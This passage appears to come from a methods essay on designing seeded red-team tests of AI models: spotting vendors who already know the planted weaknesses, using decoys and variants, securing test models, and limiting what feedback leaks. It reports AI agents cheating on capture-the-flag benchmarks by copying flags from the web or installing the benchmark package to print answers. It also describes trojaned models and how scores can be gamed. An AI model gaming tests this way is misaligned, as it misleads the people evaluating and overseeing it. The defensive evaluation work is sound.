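| 83%, 50% | 30 | 45 |
| 70%, 50% | 85 | 130 |

Few organisers will plant 60 weaknesses in one round, though they can combine a vendor's results over several rounds. Even these numbers hold only if the vendor finds each weakness independently, which it won't if several share a trigger. Maynes reports that exam programmes often make a related mistake by treating the two part-scores as independent, which exaggerates the difference.

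The calculation also assumes that the reused and fresh weaknesses are equally hard, so the organiser needs a control vendor that has had no contact with the test. If the control finds 9 of the 12 reused weaknesses and 6 of the 12 fresh ones, that 25-point gap suggests the reused ones are easier for everybody, which leaves only 8 of the 33 points to explain. With a single control, the margin of error on those 8 points is about 50 points either way, so several controls are much better than one.

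Unequal difficulty can also hide familiarity. *AICrypto* (2025) compared language models' success on 85 hacking challenges with official solutions online and 65 without. The models tended to do worse on the challenges with solutions, and the paper concludes that contamination had not meaningfully raised their scores. But if those challenges were harder, the models could have benefited from the solutions and still scored lower.

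*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. AI agents solved 14.4% of a set of old capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to recover a hidden string called a flag, but only 6.3% of challenges in live competitions. Some of that gap may come from familiarity and some from harder live challenges, but the two percentages alone don't show how much comes from each.

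An organiser can avoid most of this trouble by writing all 24 weaknesses at once and choosing at random which 12 to use first. Any difference in difficulty between the two sets is then due to chance, which Fisher's test already allows for. Zhang and colleagues had to check difficulty separately for GSM1k because they wrote its problems years after the original ones were written. A control vendor is still useful after a random split, because an attack published in the meantime may work on several of the reused weaknesses.

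### Reading the record of the search

If the organiser hosts the test model, it can log every query and when it arrived. The organiser can then see how long the vendor took to reach each finding, how many queries the vendor used, and whether the vendor went straight to an obscure trigger. For example, one AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. If a vendor's third message to that model claims to come from an Anthropic researcher, the vendor either made a very good guess or had prior information about the model.

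Exam researchers turned to timing because scores alone are a poor way to detect candidates who have already seen the questions. Looking for candidates who unexpectedly get hard questions right usually misses many cases and raises many false alarms (Qian et al., 2016). Candidates who have seen a question may also answer it faster than usual, but total time is easy to fake. Maynes describes professional impostors who answered most questions in three seconds or less, then left the computer idle for 20 or 30 minutes so that the session looked normal. An organiser should therefore time each of a vendor's findings separately.

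Sometimes the log shows that an agent copied the answer. When Lee and colleagues gave one agent web search, its success rate on the old challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source. In one case it installed the benchmark's software package and printed the answer.

Reliance on memory is harder to detect. *CyberEvolver* (2026) describes an audit for flags that an agent submitted before any meaningful interaction with the target, or without support from its earlier observations. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) lists as another sign stray comments in a solution that exactly match those in the reference solution. The equivalent in a vendor's report would be a detail that the vendor's queries could not have revealed. For example, if the report says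 that the model favours staff of three companies, but the vendor tried only one, the other two names must have come from somewhere else.

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, applied this kind of reasoning to 1,435 attempts by six AI models on 240 hacking challenges. Their system works through each run in four steps:

1. It puts the agent's actions and the target's replies in order of time.
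2. It labels each action by its stage in an attack, such as gathering information or exploiting a flaw.
3. It finds the first real exploit and the first appearance of the flag.
4. It counts the solution as genuine only if the exploit came first.

Depending on the benchmark, only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags came with a demonstrated exploit. The agents didn't necessarily remember the rest, because an agent may also come across a flag that the challenge's designers left exposed. In 127 cases the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning. Human reviewers judged that the model had worked it out in 115 of those cases and recalled it in only nine.

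Shortcuts to this analysis worked badly. A detector that looked only at the command that produced the flag marked 28.2% of the genuine solutions and 29.0% of the unsupported ones as suspect. Summary measures of whole runs did little better. Counting queries will probably work no better than those measures, so an organiser needs to read the search in order.

Even a suspiciously direct search can have an innocent explanation. Because AuditBench is public, a diligent vendor might now check every client's model for favouritism towards AI companies. The organiser should therefore find out how early unexposed vendors try the same probe. If a vendor has 400 standard probes and the one that exposes an obscure weakness is among its first five, but three out of ten unexposed vendors also try it that early, the vendor has done nothing unusual. In a random order this would happen 1.25% of the time, but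 that figure is the wrong baseline because vendors don't run their probes in random order.

It also helps to routinely ask every vendor why it tried each successful attack, before anyone mentions a suspicion. A tester with a good reason can usually give it at once, while the work is fresh.

### Decoys

A decoy is a weakness that appeared in an earlier test, or in a description of one, but is absent from the current model. A vendor that reports a decoy can't have found it in the current model.

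Exam organisers have used a similar trap. Minks, who created training material at the technology company EMC, says the firm added easy questions to its certification exams and deliberately recorded a wrong answer as the correct one. Candidates who had memorised a stolen answer key then got wrong what honest candidates got right. Caveon describes a variation that keeps an old question's options but changes its wording slightly, so that a different answer is correct. The organiser of a red-team evaluation could do this by keeping a bank's chatbot as it was and moving the weakness from spreadsheets to calendar invitations. A vendor that still reports the spreadsheet weakness is probably remembering the old test.

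In AI testing, flags from other tasks have served as accidental decoys, since submitting one can suggest that a model has seen the test before. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) reports that an agent built on GPT-3.5, when stuck, occasionally submitted flags for unrelated tasks, which raised the suspicion that the model had seen the benchmark in training. In a follow-up, the researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right.

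A vendor's report of a decoy is weak evidence of exposure unless the organiser knows how often unexposed vendors would report it too. Flattery, for example, would be a poor decoy because ordinary models flatter people. The organiser can estimate the false-alarm rate by trying the decoy on unexposed vendors, but a small trial leaves the rate uncertain. If none of ten unexposed vendors reports the decoy, the rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

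Randomly chosen details solve this problem. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, used them to catch language models that had trained on a benchmark. They added an odd phrase to some of the questions, such as an instruction to trust your intuition, and recorded a randomly drawn option as the correct answer whenever that phrase appeared. A model that trained on the questions learned to choose that option. A model that hadn't could match it only by luck. With B phrases and K options for each, the chance that a clean model matches at least t of them is:

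P = Σ (from i = t to B) C(B, i) × (1/K)^i × (1 − 1/K)^(B − i)

One phrase isn't enough to show that a model trained on the questions. With ten options, a clean model matches it 10% of the time, and two of the five clean models in the experiment did. With eight phrases, every model that had trained on the questions matched at least seven, which a clean model would do less than one time in a million.

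An organiser can copy this design with only a few decoys. Suppose an earlier test model had four weaknesses, each with a detail drawn at random from ten equally plausible ones, such as the company whose staff it favours. The new model has none of the four. If a vendor names one detail for each anyway, its chances of matching by luck are:

| Decoy details matched | Probability by luck |
|---|---|
| At least 1 of 4 | 34% |
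| At least 2 of 4 | 5.2% |
| At least 3 of 4 | 0.4% |

These figures hold whatever habits or checklists the vendor has, because the draw is random. The organiser has to limit the guesses and fix the threshold in advance, since the figures would be wrong if the vendor listed several possibilities for each weakness.

Decoys mostly catch careless vendors. A vendor that remembers the old weakness, tests for it and finds it gone will leave it out of the report, especially if the organiser demands reproducible evidence. The log may still show that the vendor tried the exact old trigger, but an automated tool with a library of past prompts would try it too. A matched decoy shows that information reached the vendor, but not that anybody cheated.

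### A different variant for each vendor

If each vendor gets a slightly different version of the same weakness, the organiser can trace a leaked description to the version it came from. For example, one vendor's model might reveal data about a fictional customer in Cork, and another's about a customer in Truro. If the second vendor reports the customer in Cork, the organiser can start its inquiries with the first vendor.

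Burket, Chapman and colleagues, in *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions*, tried this on a large scale in picoCTF 2014, a hacking competition for school pupils with 3,185 eligible teams. For each of ten problems, they generated 100 versions with different flags and assigned them to teams at random. A team that submitted a flag from a version it hadn't been assigned had probably copied it.

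Copied flags made up about 0.8% of the submissions to those problems, but 14% of the teams submitted at least one. The organisers could suggest a source in three-quarters of the cases, usually another team at the same school. They also spotted public leaks. For example, on the day a player posted his solutions on YouTube, the number of teams submitting his flag to versions it didn't match rose sharply.

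Some of the apparent copying had a harmless cause. A few pupils played in class, then formed a new team after school and reused flags they had found themselves. A freelancer who tests the same model for two vendors would leave the same trace.

Variants have to be equally difficult. In one picoCTF problem, the random encryption key for one of the 100 versions was zero, which left the message in plain text, so some teams could copy the flag. A vendor that got a version like that would look either highly skilled or already familiar with the test.

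The method also misses leaks that leave out the details. Burket and colleagues acknowledge that different flags don't stop teams from sharing how to solve a problem. With three details and four possibilities for each, an organiser can make 64 distinct versions, but a rumour that preserves only one detail narrows the source to 16 of them. Even a complete match identifies only the version. The leak could have come from the vendor that took that version, a subcontractor, or the organiser's own staff.

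### Marker strings

An organiser can also put a long random string in its test documents and debrief reports, then search the web for it and ask the language models in vendors' tools to complete it from its first few characters. A random string of 32 hexadecimal characters has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a match is almost certainly not a coincidence. It means that text containing the string has spread, though the organiser must first check that the model didn't find it in a web search or in documents from the current test.

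Finding no marker proves much less than finding one. People who describe a test to a colleague don't repeat the random string, and anyone who posts the document can remove the string first. A search engine may not have indexed the page, and a language model may have learned the weakness from a document without memorising a string that appeared once in its training data.

The picoCTF results suggest that a marker could miss much of the sharing. The organisers found only three cases of sharing in a problem whose flag was a random string of more than 40 characters, but 165 in one whose flags were the names of Disney songs. Pupils who shared a song title were four times more likely than others to type it with spaces first, which suggests that they had heard it from someone. The long-flag problem was much easier, so pupils had less reason to copy. But a planted weakness is more like a song title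 than a random string, because a tester can pass it on in one sentence.

### Retesting, discounting and accusing

An organiser needs to consider how common familiarity is before acting on any of this. *Item pre-knowledge true prevalence in clinical anatomy* used a statistical model to look for students who had seen exam questions in advance. It covered six exams, each with about 200 students and 20% of its questions repeated. In simulations, the method identified 60% to 91% of such students and cleared 68% to 98% of the others. The estimated share of students with prior knowledge was only 1.2% to 3.7%.

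If 3% of 200 students, or six, had seen the questions, the method at the best of those error rates would flag five or six of them, along with about four innocent students. At the worst rates, it would flag about four of the six and 62 innocent students. Vendors may be exposed more often than students, which would make a flag more reliable, but nobody has measured this.

*Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data* (2019), which proposes another method for exams, treats its results as warnings for administrators to verify from other sources. This seems right for vendors too. A reasonable scale of responses would be:

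| Evidence | Fair conclusion | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A gap between reused and fresh weaknesses, with no control | The reused ones may be easier, or the vendor may know them | Score the fresh ones separately and check the difficulty |
| A clear gap against controls, or several findings that the search doesn't explain | The vendor probably knew some weaknesses | Discount the reused ones and offer a retest |
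| Several random decoys matched, or details from another vendor's variant | Information from another test reached the vendor | Set the score aside, retest and investigate the route |
| Messages, documents or an admission showing who did what | A particular person or firm broke the rules | Accuse, under the procedure in the contract |

*Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* proposes dropping compromised questions from the score, and an organiser can easily do the same with planted weaknesses. The score is then less precise because it is based on fewer weaknesses. A vendor that found 6 of 12 fresh weaknesses could have a true find rate anywhere from 21% to 79%. If a contract depends on the result, a retest on new weaknesses is better. *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* suggests a retest for candidates whose estimated ability changes significantly when the suspicious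 questions are left out. A lower score on the retest doesn't prove that the vendor already knew the original weaknesses, because a vendor picked out for an unusually high score will tend to do worse the next time anyway.

Statistics from a small test can't support an accusation by themselves. Maynes quotes an exam manager at the software company Citrix who invalidated results when the odds of their arising by chance were around one in ten billion, and classed suspicious ones as "indeterminate". With 12 reused and 12 fresh weaknesses, even the most extreme result, finding all the reused ones and none of the fresh ones, has odds of about one in 2.7 million of arising by chance. Prior knowledge also doesn't always mean bad faith. One candidate in Maynes's account bought "actual questions" online, believing that the phrase was just marketing, and gave up his certification when he learned that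 the questions were real.

A vendor that wants to contest a finding needs to see the logs, the list of weaknesses involved and the control vendors' results. Its best defence is usually a dated record, such as a checklist that included the suspicious probe before the organiser first used the weakness, or an attack library entry showing that the prompt came from an unrelated job. Such a record largely removes the suspicion. The vendor can also challenge the false-alarm rate or ask to take a fresh test at the organiser's expense.

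Both sides may have good reasons not to show their evidence. The organiser can't reveal a decoy without spoiling it for later rounds, and the vendor's records may contain another client's secrets. A reviewer who works for neither side can examine all the evidence under a confidentiality agreement. The contract should name the reviewer before the first round, while neither side has a result to defend.

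## Keeping test models secret before, during and after use

An organiser that finds signs of prior knowledge has to discard results or pay for a retest, so it is better to stop the knowledge from spreading. Some spread is unavoidable, because a vendor has to interact with the test model to attack it, and the vendor's staff will remember what worked. But the organiser can limit how many people know the answers before the test and what a vendor takes away afterwards.

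### Who knows the answers beforehand

Anyone who knows the planted weaknesses could leak them. Suppose each such person has a 2% chance of passing something on in a given year, deliberately or by accident, independently of the others. If five people know the answers, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

If each person who knows about the test models independently has a 2% chance of talking, the chance that at least one of 20 people talks is 33%. The 2% is only an illustration, but cutting the list from 20 people to five would reduce the risk about as much as making each of the 20 a quarter as likely to talk.

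The organiser can also limit what each person knows. The engineers who build a model have to know its weaknesses, but not which vendors will test it. The people who score the reports need the answer key, but the vendors' names can be removed from the reports they see. Whoever negotiates with the vendors needs names and dates, but not the weaknesses. A leak is most likely to matter when one person knows both the answers and who would want them, as the PCAOB employees who helped KPMG did.

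Even an organiser with only three employees, each of whom does a bit of everything, can have rules on conflicts of interest. One example is the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests for AI systems. Its current testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, requires staff and board members to disclose any shares, advisory roles, and past or pending jobs at a company whose models the foundation tests. Anyone with such ties stays out of decisions about testing that company or publishing its results. An organiser of seeded tests should also deny people with such ties access to the answer key, since they could leak a weakness without taking part in any decision.

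### Bringing the vendor's tools to the model

If the organiser hosts the test model and lets vendors query it over the internet, it can log every query, limit the number of queries and close access at the deadline. Sending each vendor the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, is the simplest way to run a test, but it gives the vendor a permanent copy. The vendor can then attack the copy for months or use it to train its tools, and the organiser has no record of what it did. Hosted access is also realistic for a test based on a bank's chatbot, because a vendor working for the bank would probably get the same kind of access.

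Hosting is harder when a real contract would include the weights. TrojAI, a research programme funded by the US intelligence agency IARPA, found a way round this. It started in 2020, has since ended, and paid research teams to build software that detects trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the programme's testers produced 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. They published some of the models for training and kept the rest hidden. A test on the hidden models went like this:

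1. A research team packed its detector, with all the software it needed, into a single file called a container.
2. The team shared the container with NIST, which ran the tests.
3. NIST copied it to a virtual machine with no network connection and ran it on the hidden models one at a time.
4. For each model, the detector recorded one number, its estimate of the probability that the model contained a trojan.
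5. NIST compared these numbers with the truth and posted the team's score on a public leaderboard.

A team's detector could examine every weight in a hidden model, but the team saw only the results. NIST also suppressed the containers' logs on its main test server, because a detector could have used them to leak hidden data. Each team still received its score and a breakdown of its right and wrong answers at different detection thresholds.

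Reese and colleagues considered sending the hidden models to the teams to run the tests themselves. They decided against it because people could have solved some of the models by hand and learned about the trojans from the models' inputs and outputs. The drawback was that research software often needs its authors nearby to keep it running, and a team whose container crashed had to upload a new one and wait. NIST set up a second server with a few public models so that teams could find such faults quickly.

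An organiser could test a vendor's automated tools, but not its staff, on a machine with no network connection. Many tools would also fail there because they rely on a commercial language model run by another company. The organiser could supply a substitute model, but the score would then depend partly on how well the vendor's tool worked with it.

### When the test passes through other companies

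ARC Prize has a different problem, because it has to send hidden tasks to the companies whose models it tests. It therefore keeps three sets of tasks. Anyone can download the public set. It tests commercial models on a second set, which it calls semi-private because sending tasks to outside companies may leak some of them over time. Only a few trusted parties have access to the private set, which ARC Prize uses to decide its prize competition.

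The ARC Prize Foundation requires every company whose models it tests to agree to zero data retention, meaning the company doesn't keep the tasks. It doesn't enable web search for the models, since a search query could put part of a task on the web. It also tells companies not to expect repeated rounds of testing and feedback as they improve a model. If it finds that someone has targeted its hidden tasks, it can withdraw the results, announce the withdrawal, and bar the offender from future tests.

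These rules sometimes prevent a test. In 2026 Anthropic required every user of Claude Fable 5 to let the company keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model and said it would publish results if it could test without handing over the questions.

Vendor tests raise the same difficulty when a vendor's tool relies on a language model hosted elsewhere. If the organiser bans services that keep prompts, the vendor may have to leave out its best tool, and its score will understate what a client would get. If the organiser allows them, the planted weaknesses may reach another company's servers. An organiser that will never use the test model again can allow such services. Otherwise it should probably require zero retention and record which tools the vendor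 left out.

The rules should also cover transcripts, because they contain the exact prompts that exposed each weakness. A vendor will want to keep them to write its report and dispute its score. The organiser can instead keep the official log on its own server and let the vendor read it there until the appeals period ends. The contract can then require the vendor to delete its own copies, remove the successful prompts from its attack library, and not train any tool on the material, although nobody can fully verify that the vendor has complied.

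ARC Prize tries to detect leaks by watching the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so if the gap narrows, the semi-private ones may have leaked. But a narrowing gap may also mean that models can now solve nearly all the tasks in both sets. In ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, the public tasks are harder, so the foundation expects higher scores on the semi-private ones, and a leak would widen the gap instead.

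In August 2026, Google announced a technical alternative to promises about retention. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes running a Gemini Flash Lite model and outside testers' prompts together inside secure hardware. The testers can't see the model's weights, Google can't see the prompts, and both can verify this cryptographically. The partners include Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks.

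A seeded test could use the same hardware to hide the test model's weights from the vendor and the vendor's attack library from the organiser. But the organiser would then lose the log it needs to check findings and spot signs that the vendor already knew the model. It might be better to run the vendor's language model inside the secure hardware, so that the company that provides it never sees the conversations. Under either arrangement, the vendor's staff could still learn the seeded weaknesses, because they have to read the test model's replies.

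MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark measures how safely chat systems respond to hazardous requests. For each language, it has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test. The system of language models that judges the replies is also private. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, developers can also take an online practice test that uses about half of the full prompt set and the same private judge. They can use the results internally but can't publish them under the MLCommons name.

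MLCommons's public practice set of 12,000 prompts is half the size of its full set, so the official prompts presumably stay hidden. A developer who practises often could still learn what the judge accepts, even without seeing how it works. Practice models for vendors carry a similar risk if the organiser plants weaknesses in them by the same method it uses for scored models. An organiser with 20 planted weaknesses would also find it harder than MLCommons to set aside half for practice.

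### Medical laboratories and the ban on comparing results

US medical laboratories show that their results are reliable through proficiency testing, in which an outside scheme sends them samples and compares their results with the expected ones. A federal regulation, 42 CFR 493.801, forbids laboratories from discussing their results for these samples with each other until the reporting deadline. A laboratory also may not send a sample to another laboratory for any analysis that it is certified to do itself, and a laboratory that receives such a sample must notify the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which enforces the rule.

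In its guidance, CMS (2015) tells inspectors to investigate allegations of either practice as complaints. The regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Condition*, also requires the analyst and the laboratory's director to sign a statement that staff tested the samples in the same way as patients' specimens. The laboratory must keep the statement for at least two years. Some laboratories ask for more. On one staff form, *Proficiency Testing Attestation*, each employee promises not to discuss results with any other testing facility before the deadline.

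Penalties were harsher before December 2012, when Congress passed the Taking Essential Steps for Testing Act, which let the government choose a lesser penalty. Until then, a laboratory could lose its certificate because an employee had sent out a test sample as they routinely would a patient's. UCDH's *Proficiency Testing (PT) Survey and Referral & Communication Guidelines* (2008), a Californian hospital system's procedure, still describes the old law. It warns that a laboratory that intentionally refers its samples "shall have its license revoked for at least one year", a sentence the hospital system kept when it revised the document in 2020.

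Under the rules that followed, a laboratory still loses its certificate for at least a year if it repeatedly refers samples to another laboratory, or if it reports another laboratory's results as its own. Its owner and operator are also banned for at least a year. Less serious cases lead to a shorter suspension, a fine or required corrections. A similar scale would suit vendor tests, because an organiser whose only penalty is permanent exclusion will hesitate to impose it on a firm whose junior tester discussed the test too freely.

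Two parts of the laboratory rules would transfer easily. A vendor that hears about a test from someone else could be required to tell the organiser, with no penalty if it does so before the test starts. The vendor's lead tester and a director could also sign a statement that the team worked as it would for an ordinary client. The statement wouldn't prove anything, but two named people would be responsible if it were false.

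The time limit transfers less well. Laboratories may talk after the deadline because the results are in and the answers have lost most of their value. There is no such date for a seeded model that an organiser intends to reuse, so vendors have to stay silent for as long as the model is in use, which is much harder over three years than over three weeks.

CMS's *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral* (2024) suggests that, for tests outside the compulsory scheme, a laboratory can compare its work with another's by splitting a patient's specimen, but says never to do this with a proficiency sample. Vendors could likewise compare methods without leaking secret test models by using published ones, such as those in AuditBench.

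The international standard for organisations that run proficiency tests, ISO/IEC 17043, covers collusion in more general terms. It calls for each scheme's plan to include reasonable precautions against participants colluding or falsifying results, and a procedure for dealing with suspected cases. ILAC's *Publication of ISO/IEC 17043:2023* (2023), from the international body for laboratory accreditation, gave scheme providers until 31 May 2026 to move from the 2010 edition to the current one. The standard applies to many kinds of laboratory scheme, so an organiser of vendor tests could follow it, but would still have to work out which precautions are reasonable for participants whose job is to get round rules.

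### What to tell the vendor afterwards

After the test, the organiser must decide how much to reveal. Suppose a model has ten planted weaknesses: four data leaks, three cases of tool misuse and three of biased advice. A vendor reports twelve findings, including four data leaks, and seven of the twelve match planted weaknesses.

| What the organiser reveals | How it helps the vendor improve | What it gives away |
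|---|---|---|
| A total: 7 of 10 | Shows only that it missed some | Little, from a single score |
| Results by category: data leaks 4 of 4, tool misuse 2 of 3, biased advice 1 of 3 | Shows that it should work on biased advice | All four data-leak findings were right, and there are no others |
| A full debrief | Shows what it missed and how to trigger it | The complete answer key |

A full debrief is the most useful kind for the vendor, but it also damages the test most because it reveals the weaknesses the vendor missed. These tend to be the hard ones, and knowing about them would raise a later score most. An organiser that gives a full debrief should assume it can no longer use those weaknesses to test that vendor or any firm its staff later join.

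Results by category reveal a lot about the planted weaknesses when the categories are small. In the example, the vendor can now be sure of four planted weaknesses. The organiser could merge categories until each has at least six or seven weaknesses, or replace the numbers with a rough band, such as "below the average of other vendors". Either change would make the feedback less useful.

The organiser can also describe the gap in the vendor's method, for example by saying that the team never tried instructions hidden in documents, or that it gave up on most conversations after three turns. This advice also helps the vendor test clients' systems, so most of what the vendor gains is skill. However, it hints at where the remaining weaknesses are, and it takes more work because somebody has to read the log and write the advice.

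The organiser can also debrief the vendor on only some of the planted weaknesses. It might pick three of the ten at random, explain them fully and stop using them for scoring. The vendor gets some worked examples, and the other seven stay as secret as before. With so few weaknesses, the organiser will soon have to plant more.

### When the scores themselves leak information

Even total scores alone reveal information if a vendor can get enough of them. Resubmitting a list of twelve findings with a different one left out each time, as described earlier, requires at most eleven more scores. That would take up to eleven years at one score a year, but less than six days in TrojAI, where teams could submit about every 12 hours.

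TrojAI's teams couldn't use this exact trick because they submitted software, not lists, but they could tune their detectors to the scores. Reese and colleagues call this "a sort of manual gradient ascent". To measure the effect of this tuning, NIST kept a second hidden set, the holdout, which it used occasionally. After the first round, several teams also met the programme's target on the holdout, and NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) concluded that they had not collectively overfitted to the test set.

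Organisers can also give out fewer scores. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate contest, limited each team to five submissions in a week and hid the scores during that time, according to a notice to entrants, *Test phase has started*. The organisers counted submissions by team because otherwise every member could have used a full allowance. The ARC Prize competition showed entrants their scores on the semi-private set during the contest. Under the rules in ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* (2025), it reported final results on the private set once, after entries had closed.

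If entrants need frequent feedback, two algorithms from 2015 let an organiser provide it while giving away less. One is the reusable holdout, by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues:

1. The organiser has a practice set, which the developer can see, and a hidden holdout set.
2. When the developer submits a system, the organiser scores it on both.
3. If the two scores are close, the organiser reports the practice score. The developer could have calculated this alone, so it learns almost nothing about the holdout set.
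4. If the scores are further apart than a set threshold, the organiser reports the holdout score with a small random amount added, and counts this against a fixed budget. (It also varies the threshold slightly at random.)
5. When the budget runs out, the organiser stops using that holdout set.

Suppose the threshold is four points and the budget is ten answers based on the holdout score. A developer's first version scores 80% on the practice set and 79% on the holdout set. The gap is below the threshold, so the organiser reports the practice score of 80%. The second version has memorised part of the practice set, and scores 95% there but 78% on the holdout set. The organiser now reports 77%, the holdout score minus a random point, and has nine such answers left. The developer learns little beyond the fact that the improvement wasn't real.

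The other algorithm is the Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed for public leaderboards. It needs no practice set. The organiser chooses a step, such as five points, and shows a new score only when it beats the best one shown so far by more than that step. The organiser rounds each score to the nearest multiple of the step before showing it.

| Submission | True score | Score shown |
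|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 60% |
| 2 | 64% | 60% |
| 3 | 66% | 65% |
| 4 | 61% | 65% |

The developer can't tell whether the second submission was slightly better or slightly worse than the first. The Ladder also prevents a vendor from learning anything by leaving out one finding at a time, because a shorter list can never beat the best score shown. The vendor could try adding guesses instead, but in a test with 20 weaknesses, each new match is worth five points, so with a step of ten points the vendor would need at least three new matches to change the displayed score.

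Both algorithms work best on large tests. For the Ladder, the guaranteed error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of items, n. Leaving aside constants and a factor that grows slowly with the number of submissions, it is proportional to:

1 / n^(1/3)

This is about 0.05 for 10,000 items and 0.37 for 20. The guarantee is therefore almost useless on a test with 20 weaknesses, though a large step still hides individual matches.

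For most vendor tests, neither algorithm matters much, because a vendor that gets one or two scores a year can learn little from them. It learns far more from the test itself. Unlike entrants in a machine-learning contest, who never see the hidden questions, a red team spends days talking to the hidden model and knows which attacks produced something alarming. The algorithms would become useful if an accreditor let vendors submit automated tools every day, as TrojAI did.

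### The case against secrecy

This secrecy makes mistakes in the test hard to find. A vendor that can't see the planted weaknesses can't point out that one of them doesn't work, or that the scorer rejected a correct description. If three of 20 weaknesses never trigger, a vendor with a true find rate of 60% will find about 10 of the other 17 and score about 51%. It would fail a test with a pass mark of 60% without knowing why.

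FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for AI models, shows how many mistakes can survive in a private test. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems, and the research organisation Epoch AI has published only twelve of them. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* put the share with errors at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

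By then developers had been quoting FrontierMath scores for about a year and a half. According to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the agency Digital Applied, the correction raised all scores and left the rankings broadly unchanged. This makes sense, because when the answer key is wrong, every model that solves the problem correctly loses marks. Errors like these might therefore not harm a buyer who only wanted to compare vendors, but they would cause an accreditor with a pass mark to fail firms that deserved to pass.

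Publishing the problems might not have exposed the errors sooner. SWE-bench Verified was public and heavily used, yet many of its flaws also seem to have lasted until somebody deliberately looked for them.

There was also a dispute about who could see FrontierMath's problems. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and still has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. Epoch made the funding public only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems said they had not known about it. Epoch replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding a separate set from OpenAI to check. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but its competitors had to trust that it hadn't, and OpenAI could study problems that they couldn't.

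When only one competitor has access to a secret test, that unequal exposure can put the wrong firm first. Accreditors should be especially careful because their income often comes from the firms they assess. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies, but it names its donors publicly and gives them no special access to hidden tasks. If Epoch had disclosed its arrangement from the start, people could at least have considered it when reading the scores.

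Independent review can solve much of the problem if the reviewer checks the test itself. ARC Prize has a panel of three academics who review its methods and policies but not every individual result, so a panel like this could easily miss a broken task. A reviewer of a seeded test needs the answer key and access to the model, and should try to trigger every planted weakness before the first vendor starts. In the earlier illustration, adding one reviewer to the five people who already know the answers raises the yearly chance of a leak from about 10% to 11%, which seems worthwhile. An AI-assisted review like Epoch's could check more of the test, if the company running the AI model doesn't keep the material.

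The same reviewer can hear appeals. If a vendor says the scorer wrongly rejected a finding, the reviewer can run the vendor's prompts on the test model and on an unmodified copy. If the vendor disputes having missed a weakness, the reviewer can confirm that the weakness works and that nothing in the log came close to it, without revealing what it was. This may not satisfy the vendor, but it is better than having to trust the organiser that marked it down.

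An organiser can also prove that it hasn't changed the answer key after seeing the vendors' reports. Before the test, it adds a long random string to the key and publishes a hash of the result, a short fingerprint that changes completely if the text is altered. The random string stops vendors from guessing possible keys and comparing hashes. Once the organiser no longer plans to reuse the weaknesses, it publishes the key and the string so that anyone can check that they produce the same hash. This check would reveal any change to the key, but it wouldn't detect mistakes in the original.

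Publishing test models after they are retired lets outsiders look for those mistakes. NIST arranged to publish the hidden models from TrojAI's first round soon after it ended, and a holdout set from the tenth round appears in a US government data catalogue as NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*. Researchers could then check NIST's work and use the models in their own, but they could also study how NIST had planted the trojans. TrojAI could accept this because its testers kept moving to new tasks and new kinds of trigger. If an organiser has only one planting method, publishing its models would help vendors recognise its next test. Such an organiser might do better to publish the list of weaknesses and the evidence that each one worked, while keeping the models and training data private.

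Publication also comes too late for some vendors. A firm that lost a contract because of a faulty test gains little from learning about the fault two years later. It needs a way to appeal within weeks, while the buyer can still change the decision.

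## Rotating and retiring test models

Each vendor that attacks a test model learns something about it, however carefully the organiser guards the model. Changing the planted weaknesses makes that knowledge less useful. The organiser could keep one model for everyone, draw each vendor's weaknesses at random from a bank, or build a new model for each round and let all the vendors attack it at the same time.

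| | Who gains an unfair advantage | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed model | Later vendors, and any vendor that takes the test again | The whole answer key |
| Random draws from a bank | Vendors that have taken or heard about many earlier tests | Every weakness used so far |
| A new model each round | Vendors that know the organiser's planting method, or hear answers before the deadline | The planting method, and answers passed on during the round |

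With a fixed model, even small leaks add up. Suppose six vendors are tested one after another on the same model, which has 20 seeded weaknesses, and each vendor finds on average half of the weaknesses it hasn't heard about. If the first vendor has heard about none and each later vendor has heard about two more than the one before it, their expected scores are 50%, 55%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 75%. The organiser might conclude that the last vendor is the best, or that the whole industry is improving. Drawing lots for the order would give every vendor the same chance of going last, but the scores would be just as inflated. A fixed model is still reasonable for a buyer who tests three vendors in the same month and then discards the model.

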